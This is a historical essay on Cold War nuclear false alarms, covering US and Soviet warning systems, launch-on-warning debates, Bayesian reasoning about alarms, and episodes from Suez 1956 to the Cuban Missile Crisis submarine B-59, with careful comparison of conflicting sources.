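# Cold War near misses: false alarms in times of political crisis, and what they show about advanced AI

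## How missile warning worked and what a false alarm could set off

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts to detect incoming nuclear missiles and bombers. Between 1956 and 1995 these early warning networks, or the people reading them, several times reported attacks that were not happening, and some of those false alarms came when the two governments already feared war. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studies nuclear accidents, has argued that the American false alerts of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse during serious tension with Moscow. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records, paraphrases him as saying that officials might have been "jumpier" and launched bombers "or worse". Nobody can test this argument by repeating the alerts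 under worse conditions, so judging it requires some knowledge of what an alarm could set off.

Popular accounts confuse false alarms with weapons accidents and with misreadings of an adversary's actions. A false alarm is a report of an attack when there is none. A weapons accident is damage to a weapon. In September 1977, for example, a Soviet crew in Kamchatka ruptured the fuel tanks of an armed missile while loading it onto a submarine. The missile burned and exploded, throwing its warhead into the water undamaged. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks that even an accidental nuclear detonation would probably not have led to escalation in most cases. A government can misread an adversary's actions even when every machine works correctly. Washington took the Soviet missile program of the 1970s for an attempt to gain a first-strike capability,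 but by Podvig's account Moscow neither had such a capability nor planned to use one. A false alarm can lead to a misreading, because it prompts military precautions that the other side may see and misinterpret.

### From the sensors to the command posts

The American system of about 1980 is well documented because two senators investigated it after two false alerts that June. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), divided the system into sensors, computers with their communication links, and command posts. An infrared satellite detected the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and the system compared that heat signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Within minutes, ground radars detected the missile itself in flight. Pave Paws radars on the east and west coasts scanned for missiles launched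 from submarines. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, with sites in Greenland, Alaska and England, scanned for intercontinental missiles.

The data went to four command posts. The first was the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado. The second belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The third was the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the fourth was its alternate in Maryland. Satellites and Pave Paws sent data directly to all four, but every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analyzed the data and passed on the results. The other three posts therefore depended on one set of computers and one set of lines for the information from those sensors. NORAD also sent constant filler messages down the same lines to show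 that they were open.

The main protection against error was two-sensor confirmation (the military term is dual phenomenology), the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics must both detect an attack. Various things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat that resembles a missile launch but do not show up on radar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), by a serving Air Force officer, says that no significant action followed a satellite report until another source verified it, "except in cases of early, substantial single-source evidence". That is a large exception, and the rule also gave no protection against faults in the computers that combined the sensor data or the equipment that sent out the results. Staff could catch those faults only by checking the original sensor data.

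There was little time to check whether a warning was real. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to reach its target. The early radars gave about 15 minutes of warning, and the infrared satellites of the 1970s raised that to between 25 and 30. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner, and the radar systems of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes of warning.

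At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser. A West Coast radar had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In a memorandum written the same day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it "very chilling" to wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". No second radar confirmed the track, the predicted time of impact was passing, and the duty officer decided not to escalate the call. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Confirmation from a second radar is a weaker check than confirmation from a second kind of sensor.

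### The American conferences

Odom had joined the second of three types of conference call. The first was the missile display conference, which duty officers at the command posts held to review the data when a sensor reported a possible missile. They held well over a thousand of these routine conferences in 1979. Each ended when NORAD's commander judged whether North America faced a threat.

If a threat seemed possible, the officers convened a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could order first steps to help forces survive. The last stage was a missile attack conference, with the President on the line. According to Hart and Goldwater, nobody had convened one by October 1980. Under a White House procedure sheet of February 1977, published by the National Security Archive, the President had no part in a threat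 assessment conference, but the call became a missile attack conference immediately if NORAD rated the threat "medium or high". The sheet also lists a separate call, NUCFLASH, for an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained launch or detonation.

Some false alarms began with real missile launches that the sensors had detected correctly. In March 1980 the Soviet Union test-fired submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the projected impact area of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers called a threat assessment conference and ended it five minutes later, once they had established that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, according to a White House account in the National Security Archive's collection.

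The military took some steps before the conferences had reached a conclusion. During one of the June 1980 alerts, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines in less than two minutes. According to a fact sheet from that month, also published by the National Security Archive, SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Hart and Goldwater defended the practice, arguing that a bomber on the runway has only minutes to escape and that starting its engines does not send it to a target. They also wanted to keep the job of deciding whether an attack was under way separate from the job of responding to it.

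### Launch on warning or retaliation after impact

A President who joined a missile attack conference would have faced a choice that planners had argued over since the late 1950s. Launch on warning means firing missiles after detecting an attack and before any warhead has exploded. Retaliation after impact means waiting for actual nuclear explosions. (American documents also speak of "launch under attack", which the Joint Chiefs defined in the same way as launch on warning, though some commanders drew a distinction.)

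The National Security Archive (2019) used declassified papers to trace the American debate over launch on warning. The argument for it was that Minuteman missiles sat in fixed silos, which accurate Soviet warheads might one day destroy. An attacker who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack, and Harold Brown, later Carter's defense secretary, thought the prospect would make a Soviet strike "a relatively risky and unattractive" idea. The argument against it was that a false alarm could trigger a launch, and ballistic missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled. Paul Nitze, a hawk on most Soviet questions, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a "time of intense crisis".

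The United States would have had little time to respond to an attack by intercontinental missiles alone, but a response was possible. A 1975 RAND Corporation study estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. Subtracting those seven minutes from the satellite warning time left roughly 20 minutes to check the data, reach the President and decide. Submarine missiles could arrive much sooner. In one scenario in a 1981 Pentagon report, attacks on the command system began 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface, and no combination of equipment and procedure was fast enough.

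The United States put a launch-under-attack option into its war plan on 1 October 1979, two days before Odom's telephone call. Odom wanted it withdrawn because he thought the warning system was not good enough to establish that the missile fields were under attack, but it stayed in the plan. President Reagan later stated in a directive that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners unsure what it would do. So an American President who received a false alarm in the 1980s would have had a prepared option to fire, but no obligation to use it.

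### The Soviet preliminary command

Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, according to Podvig. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy the Soviet force in its silos. Soviet radars stood on Soviet territory, so they would have detected incoming missiles too late for the leadership to make a decision, and satellites did not change this much. Planners accepted heavy losses instead. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

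The procedure followed from that choice. The early-warning command centers sent an alarm to the General Staff, where the duty officer would validate it and then set up a conference call among the political and military leaders. In peacetime the Soviet system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the leaders agreed, they could issue a "preliminary command", which switched on the channels through which such an order could later pass. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the leaders could still decide not to respond. Podvig argues that the threshold for giving the preliminary command was "not prohibitively high" because the command itself killed nobody. The preliminary command also authorized a reserve command post to order a launch if explosions had occurred and contact with the leadership had been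 lost. In Podvig's account, this arrangement always required human judgment.

If this is right, the worst that a Soviet false alarm could have done under standard procedure was to make a later launch possible, which matters for judging episodes such as the satellite alarm of September 1983. But the evidence is thin and comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of quick-launch postures, held that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the warning systems improved. Podvig himself accepts that the system technically allowed launch on warning. The preliminary command is therefore best understood as the limit set by procedure, though leaders under enough pressure might have gone beyond it. The 2020 and 2024 versions of Russian doctrine list "reliable data" on a missile launch among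 the conditions that allow nuclear use.

### Alert levels

Governments could also change the readiness of their forces before any alarm came. The Pentagon devised the American scale of defense conditions, or DEFCONs, in 1959. The descriptions below follow the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition*, and the code names used in exercises come from an official NORAD history.

| Level | Exercise name | Meaning |
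|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal peacetime readiness |
| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | Normal, with more intelligence work and tighter security |
| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Readiness above normal |
| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | Further increase, short of the maximum |
| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | Maximum readiness |

The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) explains that military commands can be at different DEFCON levels at the same time. The system was first used in May 1960, when a summit in Paris collapsed over the shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane and Defense Secretary Thomas Gates raised the level from 4 to 3. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* describes this step as precautionary. Strategic Air Command (SAC) went to DEFCON 2 on 24 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, according to the National Security Archive (2020).

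Washington also used alerts as diplomatic signals, ordering them "almost routinely" to deter opponents or support its aims in a dispute, according to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021). Such a signal works only if the other side, which has its own warning officers, notices it.

### What an alarm is worth as evidence

Soviet planners expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis, and American officials likewise thought an attack from a clear sky unlikely. Podvig counts this expectation among the things that let Soviet officers dismiss false alarms. In a crisis the same reasoning gives less comfort, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows by how much:

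posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the alarm. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alarm is if an attack is under way than if none is. The posterior odds are the odds one should give an attack after the alarm.

Suppose a household smoke alarm sounds on 95 percent of evenings when the house is on fire and on 2 percent of evenings when it is not, usually because of cooking. Its likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 2, or 47.5, which means that an alarm multiplies the odds of a fire by 47.5. On an ordinary evening those odds might be 1 to 10,000. An alarm raises them to about 1 to 210, so it is almost certainly false. If the house next door is burning and sparks are blowing across, the odds before any alarm might be 1 to 20, and the same alarm raises them to more than 2 to 1.

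Adjusting the alarm doesn't fix the problem either. A more sensitive setting might catch 99 percent of fires but sound on 10 percent of ordinary evenings, which cuts the likelihood ratio to about 10. A less sensitive setting gives fewer false alarms but misses more fires. Hart and Goldwater described the same trade-off as "a continuing problem" for the infrared satellites, which had to detect every launch without sending the command posts too many irrelevant detections.

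A second detector helps far more. If a heat sensor has the same error rates as the smoke alarm and makes its mistakes independently, the two ratios multiply to about 2,250. On the ordinary evening, the odds are still more than 4 to 1 against a fire even when both go off. If both devices share a faulty circuit that sets them off together, the second adds almost no information, and an owner who still multiplies the ratios will be badly overconfident that there is a fire.

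Bayes' rule gives the odds, but deciding what to do also requires a threshold, the degree of belief at which someone acts. A sensible threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. SAC could reasonably start bomber engines on poor evidence, because the crews could shut them down again. Odds of two to one are enough to justify leaving a house, but launching a missile would require much higher odds.

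## The first errors of the warning network, 1956 to 1967

The alarm of November 1956 came from four ordinary military reports that together looked like a single Soviet plan. The United States had no missile-warning radars or warning satellites at the time.

### Suez, 5 November 1956

In 1956, Britain and France were attacking Egypt at the Suez Canal. The Soviet government had proposed joint military action with Washington to stop them, and had warned London and Paris that it was considering non-nuclear rocket attacks on both cities. Alan Phillips, a campaigner for the abolition of nuclear weapons, describes one night during the crisis in a list of mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. The American military headquarters in Europe received four reports that night, all of which turned out to have innocent explanations.

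| Report | Explanation in Phillips's list |
|---|---|
| Unidentified aircraft over Turkey, and the Turkish air force on alert | A flight of swans |
| 100 Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria | A much smaller, routine escort for Syria's president, who was flying home from Moscow |
| A British Canberra bomber shot down over Syria | Mechanical trouble forced it down |
| The Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles | A scheduled exercise |

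General Andrew Goodpaster, President Eisenhower's staff secretary, reportedly worried that these events might trigger NATO's plan for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

The evidence for all this is fairly thin. Where accounts of a mishap differ, Phillips follows Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993), but in his entry on Suez he doesn't say who cleared up the reports, how long it took, or whether any unit changed its readiness. One of the explanations is also doubtful, because a Syrian fighter did shoot down a British Canberra on 6 November. The third report may therefore have been more or less true, though it would still have been evidence of Syrian air defense and not of a Soviet offensive.

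Suppose an officer judged each of the four reports five times more likely if Moscow was about to intervene than if it was not. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives 625, enough to turn odds of 1 to 100 into about 6 to 1 in favor of an intervention. But the reports were not entirely independent, so 625 is too high. If the Turkish air force went on alert because of the swans, its alert was not additional evidence of an intervention.

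The officer would also have to consider how many other reports came in. If a headquarters receives 200 reports on a crisis night, and one in 50 looks hostile by mistake, it should expect four hostile-looking reports even if there is no Soviet plan. A crisis makes it easier to mistake those four reports for evidence of a plan, because everyone already has in mind a plan they would fit.

### The moon over Thule, 5 October 1960

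In 1960 the network's first long-range missile-warning radars, at Thule in Greenland, set off the highest level of alarm less than a week after entering service. Relations with Moscow were poor after the U-2 affair and the failed Paris summit that May, but no confrontation was as acute as Suez had been.

According to Thomas Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study, the radars swept the sky with two fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and the computer used its position and speed to estimate where it would land. On 5 October the moon rose through the lower fan, and NORAD's display went to alarm level five. The moon took another 20 minutes to reach the upper fan, which is most of an intercontinental missile's flight time. The computer predicted no points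 of impact, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) gives the same explanation and adds that SAC also treated the alarm as false.

The radars had a range of about 2,500 nautical miles, but they could also detect the moon, which is much farther away. A radar measures distance by the delay between a pulse and its echo. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses. The late echo of one pulse can look like the prompt echo of a later one, which makes the moon appear much closer than it is. Engineers later kept the moon's echoes out of the computer. Thule also did not yet have its tracking radar, which was meant partly to reduce false alarms. Construction of the tracker began only that month and finished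 in July 1961.

Popular versions are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that the signals indicated an attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Wright also notes that officers calmly check the system in some accounts and are close to panic in others. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Alice in Wonderland* reproduces a passage from a 1973 book in which crews scrambled aircraft and fueled missiles. Neither official history mentions such preparations, and the passage wrongly calls the Greenland radar "White Alice", the name of a communications network in Alaska. A Time magazine review of a television re-creation, published while Kennedy was President, described officers thinking of advising Washington to retaliate. Even in that version, the commander rejected the alarm because the computers showed no launch or impact point.

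There is also a story that officers reassured themselves by noting that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. He was indeed there, for a session of the United Nations. Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, printed the story only about a year after the alarm. In its version, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the Canadian officer in charge of NORAD that day, asked where Khrushchev was, and the answer was one reason for not retaliating. Neither official history mentions this exchange in its account of the alarm, nor does Time. The conversation may well have taken place, but the documented reason for dismissing the alarm is that impact predictions were missing.

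If Slemon did ask, it was a good question, because Khrushchev's presence in New York lowered the prior probability of an attack. The newspaper's writer pointed out that an attack would have seemed more credible if Khrushchev had been working from a blast shelter.

More false alarms followed. Vehicles near the antennas and test equipment inside the site caused electrical interference, which was easy to discount because it showed up in only one fan. Satellites and their fragments were harder to dismiss because they crossed both fans. They set off alarms at Thule and at the second site, Clear in Alaska, until engineers modified the system in July 1961. Each repair dealt with a cause that had already appeared. Radar operators elsewhere again mistook satellites for missiles during the Cuban crisis of 1962.

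### The dead lines of 24 November 1961

SAC's headquarters lost contact with both NORAD and the warning radars on the night of 24 November 1961. East Germany had built the Berlin Wall in August, and American and Soviet tanks had faced each other in the city in October. *4-Minute Nightmare*, a press account in the CIA's files, describes the Berlin crisis as "at its peak" but adds that intelligence had reported no Soviet preparations for a strike.

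General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, could think of two explanations, both of which seemed unlikely. Either an enemy had cut the lines, or several supposedly independent lines had coincidentally failed at the same moment. SAC alerted its bomber bases, and crews started their engines with orders not to take off. The lines came back after just over four minutes, but SAC let the bombers keep moving to be safe. Twelve and a half minutes after Power's first order, the full alert force, half of SAC's bombers, was waiting to take off.

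Accounts differ on what showed that there had been no attack. Phillips credits a B-52 crew flying near Thule, who reached the radar station by radio and reported no attack. In the press account, the restored lines quickly showed that the radars were unharmed, so the claim in Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* that only the crew's radio contact averted a response is probably too strong.

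Nor do the accounts agree on what broke. Phillips blames an overheated motor at a relay station, while Disaster-Wise (2014), a blog, blames a telephone technician working on a microwave link near Colorado Springs. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung blames an AT&T switch. All three place the fault at a single point in Colorado, which is the part that matters here. Phillips also makes a slip in listing Fylingdales, in England, among the radar sites that SAC lost. By Ray's account, Fylingdales did not begin operating until September 1963. (Elsewhere in the list Phillips dates the first faulty-chip alert of June 1980 to 1979, so his details need checking.)

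The planners had tried to avoid this. One route from Thule ran by submarine cable to Newfoundland and then overland through New York, Georgia and Texas. Since September 1961, a second route had run by radio to Baffin Island and Labrador and then overland. The radio route was useful when fishing trawlers cut the submarine cables, which Ray lists among the system's early problems. But both routes ended at Colorado Springs, so they could not protect SAC from a fault there. SAC depended on data from Colorado Springs because, as Wainstein and colleagues record, Air Force headquarters had rejected plans to send missile data to SAC directly from the radar sites.

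Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent safeguards or makes them give false information. The fault removes the protection the extra lines should have given and misleads anyone trying to work out why they have all gone dead.

Suppose three lines each fail on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three lines fail on the same day once in a billion days, or about once in 2.7 million years. If all three run through one relay that fails on one day in 1,000, they fail together about once in 2.7 years.

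Suppose that an attack would certainly cut all three lines, and that the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million. The table shows what an officer should conclude when the lines go dead.

| Belief about the lines | Chance of losing all three on a day without an attack | Odds once all three are dead |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly independent | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 to 1 for an attack |
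| Certainly share a relay | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 against |
| 99 percent sure they are independent | About 1 in 100,000 | 10 to 1 against |

In the last row, an officer who allows even a 1 percent chance of a hidden shared relay should conclude that there is probably no attack, because even that small chance makes a shared fault far more likely than the one-in-a-billion coincidence. In a crisis, the same officer might put the daily chance of an attack at one in 10,000. The odds then become 10 to 1 in favor of an attack, though nothing about the lines has changed. If the officer knew that the lines shared a relay, the odds would still be 10 to 1 against.

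Power's two explanations did not include a shared relay, but the precaution he ordered did not require him to be sure of an attack.

### When silence counts as a signal

An attacker would have good reason to blind the warning system first. Wainstein and colleagues observe that an enemy could jam or attack the radars, but that the interference could itself be a sign of attack. Treating it as one makes a surprise attack harder, but it also means that an ordinary breakdown can cause a false alarm if it is mistaken for interference.

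The Bomb Alarm System had a related weakness. It used optical sensors near likely targets to report nuclear explosions. Command post displays showed green for normal, yellow for a sensor out of contact and red for an explosion. In November 1965 a power failure blacked out much of the northeastern United States. According to Phillips, every alarm in the area should have turned yellow, but two in different cities turned red because of circuit errors. The pattern fitted a nuclear attack that had also knocked out the power. The command center of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, though apparently the military did not. The blackout exposed two wiring faults at once that might otherwise have stayed hidden for years.

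### The solar storm of 23 May 1967

On 23 May 1967, interference disrupted the Arctic warning radars. Egypt had just closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and the Six-Day War was less than two weeks away. According to National Geographic, emergency action controller Al Buckles and senior officers at SAC's underground command post were on the telephone to NORAD and the Pentagon. They had less than 30 minutes to decide whether the interference was natural or the Soviet Union was jamming the radars to hide an attack.

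The cause was a burst of radio noise from the sun. A large solar eruption can produce such noise across a very wide range of frequencies, including the 404 to 446 megahertz band that the warning radars used. Receivers built to detect faint echoes from thousands of miles away also pick up this noise, and it can look like deliberate jamming on the operator's screen.

Air Force officers at NORAD forecast space weather, the effects of solar activity on equipment and communications. Delores Knipp, a space physicist at the University of Colorado, reconstructed the episode with colleagues in the journal *Space Weather* in 2016. She told CBS News that these officers were trying to persuade the chain of command that the storm was to blame while SAC was putting more aircraft on "ready to launch" status. Information from NORAD and SAC apparently met at the Pentagon before it reached the President.

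The forecasters could offer an innocent explanation for several simultaneous failures, which Power had lacked in 1961, and their evidence did not come from the radars. They did not prevent every precaution, and it is hard to know how near SAC came to launching bombers. SAC could normally recall its bombers after take-off, but a storm that disturbed radio communications could have made that harder.

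Building radars in Greenland, Alaska and England protected the network against a broken antenna or an accident at one site. It gave much less protection against the sun, because all three sites used radio waves in the same band. The next system, which entered service in 1968, detected missiles by bouncing radio signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere that solar storms also disturb. The United States had no operational infrared warning satellite until 1971.

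## False warnings and misread signals in the Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would blockade the island. He warned that an attack on any target in the United States or Latin America would bring full retaliation against the Soviet homeland. The crisis ended on the morning of 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a private commitment to remove American missiles from Turkey (Katzenstein, *The Missiles of 1962*, 2025).

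In those six days, people made at least five errors that looked like an attack or could have looked like one to the other side. The table separates problems with equipment, procedures, and how people interpreted what they saw and heard.

| Episode | Equipment | Procedure | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volk Field, 25 October | A miswired alarm | A ban on drills, which left crews no innocent explanation | Pilots took the klaxon for war |
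| U-2 over Siberia, 27 October | No fault known | A polar route with only a sextant to check position | The pilot thought he was on course |
| Submarine B-59, 27 October | Unreliable radio contact with Moscow | Signalling rules that never reached the captain | The captain took signals for an attack |
| Moorestown, 28 October | No fault known | A test tape on a working radar, and no notice of passing satellites | Operators took a simulation and a satellite for a missile |
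| Laredo, 28 October | No means of testing the radar quickly | A voice report that did not make clear which station was calling | Operators took a satellite for two missiles |

Only at Volk Field did a fault in the equipment produce the false signal.

### The bear at Duluth, 25 October

NORAD's main job in 1962 was still to stop bombers. On the day of Kennedy's speech, it dispersed 155 interceptors to 20 bases in under six hours and put its crews on five-minute alert, according to NORAD command historian Lance Blyth in an article for the American Historical Association (2014). Many of these fighters carried a nuclear air-to-air rocket designed to destroy a whole formation of Soviet bombers with one explosion.

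One of the dispersal bases was Volk Field, a National Guard airfield in Wisconsin that was fully operational only in summer. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, an official study written soon afterwards by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, notes that the door of the airfield's only available hangar was 18 inches too low for the tail of an F-106. Some of the interceptors had apparently moved to Volk Field from Indiana that same day.

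Late in the evening, a guard at the air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence and shot at it. Sabotage alarms went off across the region, but at Volk Field a wiring mistake instead set off the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. Phillips, following Sagan in a list for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, explains that the pilots knew there would be no practice alerts at DEFCON 3, so they believed war had begun. Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021) quotes one pilot, Dan Barry, who remembered "almost expecting to see inbound nuclear missiles".

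The ban on drills was sensible because in normal times a crew that hears a klaxon can assume it is a drill, which slows everyone down. Without drills, the klaxon would have been much better evidence of an attack if only an attack could set it off.

Someone at Volk Field called Duluth and learned that the alarm was a mistake, and an officer drove onto the runway with lights flashing to stop the aircraft. Sagan told Racket that the pilots had started their engines, while Phillips writes that they were already starting down the runway. The crews had five minutes to take off, so the mistake probably lasted no longer than that.

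In the official study, McMullen and colleagues instead describe confusion at Duluth itself, where a squadron heard a klaxon it could not identify, started its F-106s moving, and recalled them before take-off. The base then changed its alarm system. Their account of that night does not mention Volk Field, and they are less sure about the animal, which they call "probably a bear". Both versions may be true, since they concern different airfields and Barry's memory supports the Volk Field one.

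Popular accounts exaggerate what the interceptors could have done. *How One Black Bear Almost Set Off World War III* describes the officer on the runway stopping pilots from potentially "nuking the USSR", but their planes were short-range fighters armed to shoot down aircraft. Sagan himself told Racket that there would have been "many steps to all-out nuclear war".

A more realistic danger was that the pilots would shoot at American bombers. SAC had dispersed its B-47s on 23 October, giving the air defense forces little or no warning. According to McMullen and colleagues, the region that included Duluth and Volk Field lacked some of the route information it needed to let SAC's bombers through safely. Pilots who took off that night would have been looking for Soviet bombers when some of the bombers in the air might be American, and each pilot flew alone with a nuclear weapon. A nuclear explosion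 over the Great Lakes would also have seemed to confirm that the war had started.

### A U-2 over Siberia, 27 October

Captain Charles Maultsby was flying a U-2 spy plane from Alaska to the North Pole and back to collect air samples, a mission unrelated to Cuba. Dobbs (2008) reconstructed the ten-hour flight from government documents and Maultsby's unpublished journals. The route was new, and over the pole a pilot could check his position only by taking star sights with a sextant, which the northern lights interfered with. Maultsby unknowingly crossed into Soviet airspace at 11:59 a.m. Washington time, according to HistoryNet.

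The error was discovered when the crew of a rescue plane supporting the flight saw the sun beginning to rise and Maultsby told them he could not see it, which meant he had to be far west of his planned route. The National Interest's *A U-2 Spyplane Went Missing Over the North Pole* takes this detail from a book by Norman Polmar and John Gresham. Maultsby also picked up a radio station playing balalaika music.

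By then Soviet MiG fighters had taken off from two airfields with orders to shoot the U-2 down. The Air Force sent two F-102 interceptors to escort it home and keep the MiGs out of American airspace. The interceptors normally carried conventional missiles, but ground crews had replaced these with nuclear Falcon missiles when the squadron went to DEFCON 3, according to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*. Phillips adds that either pilot could have fired them at his own discretion. Maultsby ran out of fuel over Siberia and glided back to Alaska, and the American and Soviet fighters never met.

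Nobody is known to have reported an attack because of this flight, but there was a danger that a Soviet officer would. More than 100,000 American troops were preparing to invade Cuba, and an officer could have mistaken a lone aircraft from Alaska for a last reconnaissance flight before a strike. The aircraft could also have been mistaken for a bomber, as Khrushchev pointed out to Kennedy in a letter the next day.

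If anyone in Moscow had drawn that conclusion, the White House could not have corrected it quickly. The Air Force took an hour and a quarter to tell Kennedy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that the plane was missing over the Soviet Union, according to the History News Network (2008). The Daily Beast's *How the Aurora Borealis Almost Started World War III* reports that General Power at SAC heard at about 12:30 p.m., half an hour after the U-2 crossed the border. Washington and Moscow had no hot line until 1963. U-2 pilots already had orders to stay 100 miles away from Soviet airspace, but a pilot who did not know his position could not follow them.

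### Submarine B-59, 27 October

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October. Each carried one nuclear torpedo of about 15 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the US Navy did not know about these torpedoes. The Navy had orders to make the submarines surface and identify themselves, not to attack them.

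The US Navy used practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface. On 24 October it set out a procedure in which American ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals" and the submarine would come up heading east. Washington sent the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders said in later interviews that it never reached them, according to the National Security Archive (2012). John Peterson, an American officer who took part in the hunt for the submarines, acknowledged that the charges may have sounded very different to the men underneath.

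Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was aboard B-59 and described the voyage at a Moscow conference in 1997. In the talk, published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he recalled temperatures of 50°C in the compartments and over 60°C near the diesel engines, too much carbon dioxide, too little drinking water, and sailors fainting. The submarines had unreliable contact with headquarters and followed the crisis through fragments of American public radio broadcasts. Their officers knew the situation was tense, but by Arkhipov's account they learned only after returning home that it had been on the verge of war.

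On the evening of 27 October, B-59's batteries ran down, forcing the submarine to surface among American warships. Accounts of what its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did that day differ in important ways. Vadim Orlov led the radio intercept team on B-59. Ryurik Ketov, who was not there, commanded B-4, another of the four submarines.

| | Orlov | Ketov | Arkhipov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where he was | On B-59, but not on the conning tower | On B-4 | On B-59's conning tower with Savitsky |
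| When the danger came | Underwater, during the practice charges | On the surface | On the surface |
| The nuclear torpedo | Savitsky ordered the crew to make it ready | Savitsky called for it, but the order never reached the torpedo officer | Not mentioned, apart from the headline of a press article |
| What ended the danger | Arkhipov calmed Savitsky and they decided to surface | Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back | Savitsky's sight returned and he could see that the plane was firing past the submarine |

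In Orlov's version, Savitsky shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all." Burr and Blanton report that the other commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. In a 2012 interview summarized by the National Security Archive (2022), Ketov said that Savitsky thought war had started and called for an urgent dive, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. The delay gave Arkhipov time to calm Savitsky. B-59 then signalled to the Americans to stop their provocations.

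Arkhipov's account is the only one from the tower. He described a plane that switched on powerful searchlights one to three seconds before it opened fire. The light hurt the men's eyes so much that Savitsky could not give orders or understand what was happening. When he could see again, the shells were clearly going past the submarine. Arkhipov said that further passes by the aircraft (12 in all) worried them less after that.

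By this account the captain was confused for a few minutes at most, and the blinding light may have helped by stopping him from acting. Arkhipov asked his audience to imagine that Savitsky had ordered an emergency dive after the first shots. Once the submarine was underwater, he said, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or around it, adding, "That is war." A dive would have protected the crew but removed their best chance of finding out that they were not under attack.

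The National Security Archive regards Arkhipov's talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the torpedo. This may read too much into the talk, since Arkhipov offered the dive only as a hypothetical. But his silence about the nuclear torpedo is not evidence against the story either, because he was angry about a 1995 newspaper article based on Orlov's account, which he considered part of a campaign to defame the Soviet military. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 also does not mention an incident on B-59.

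Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo. Two more officers from B-59, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, said so, but they spoke decades later and had not been on the tower. There is much less evidence that the crew came close to firing it.

Orlov, Ketov and Arkhipov do not describe the vote in the best-known version of the story, in which three officers had to agree before B-59 could fire, two voted yes and Arkhipov voted no. Orlov recalled Savitsky consulting Arkhipov and the political officer before surfacing, which may be where the story of a vote came from. Arkhipov's part in calming Savitsky is better supported, but the evidence comes from Orlov and Ketov, because Arkhipov never claimed it in his talk.

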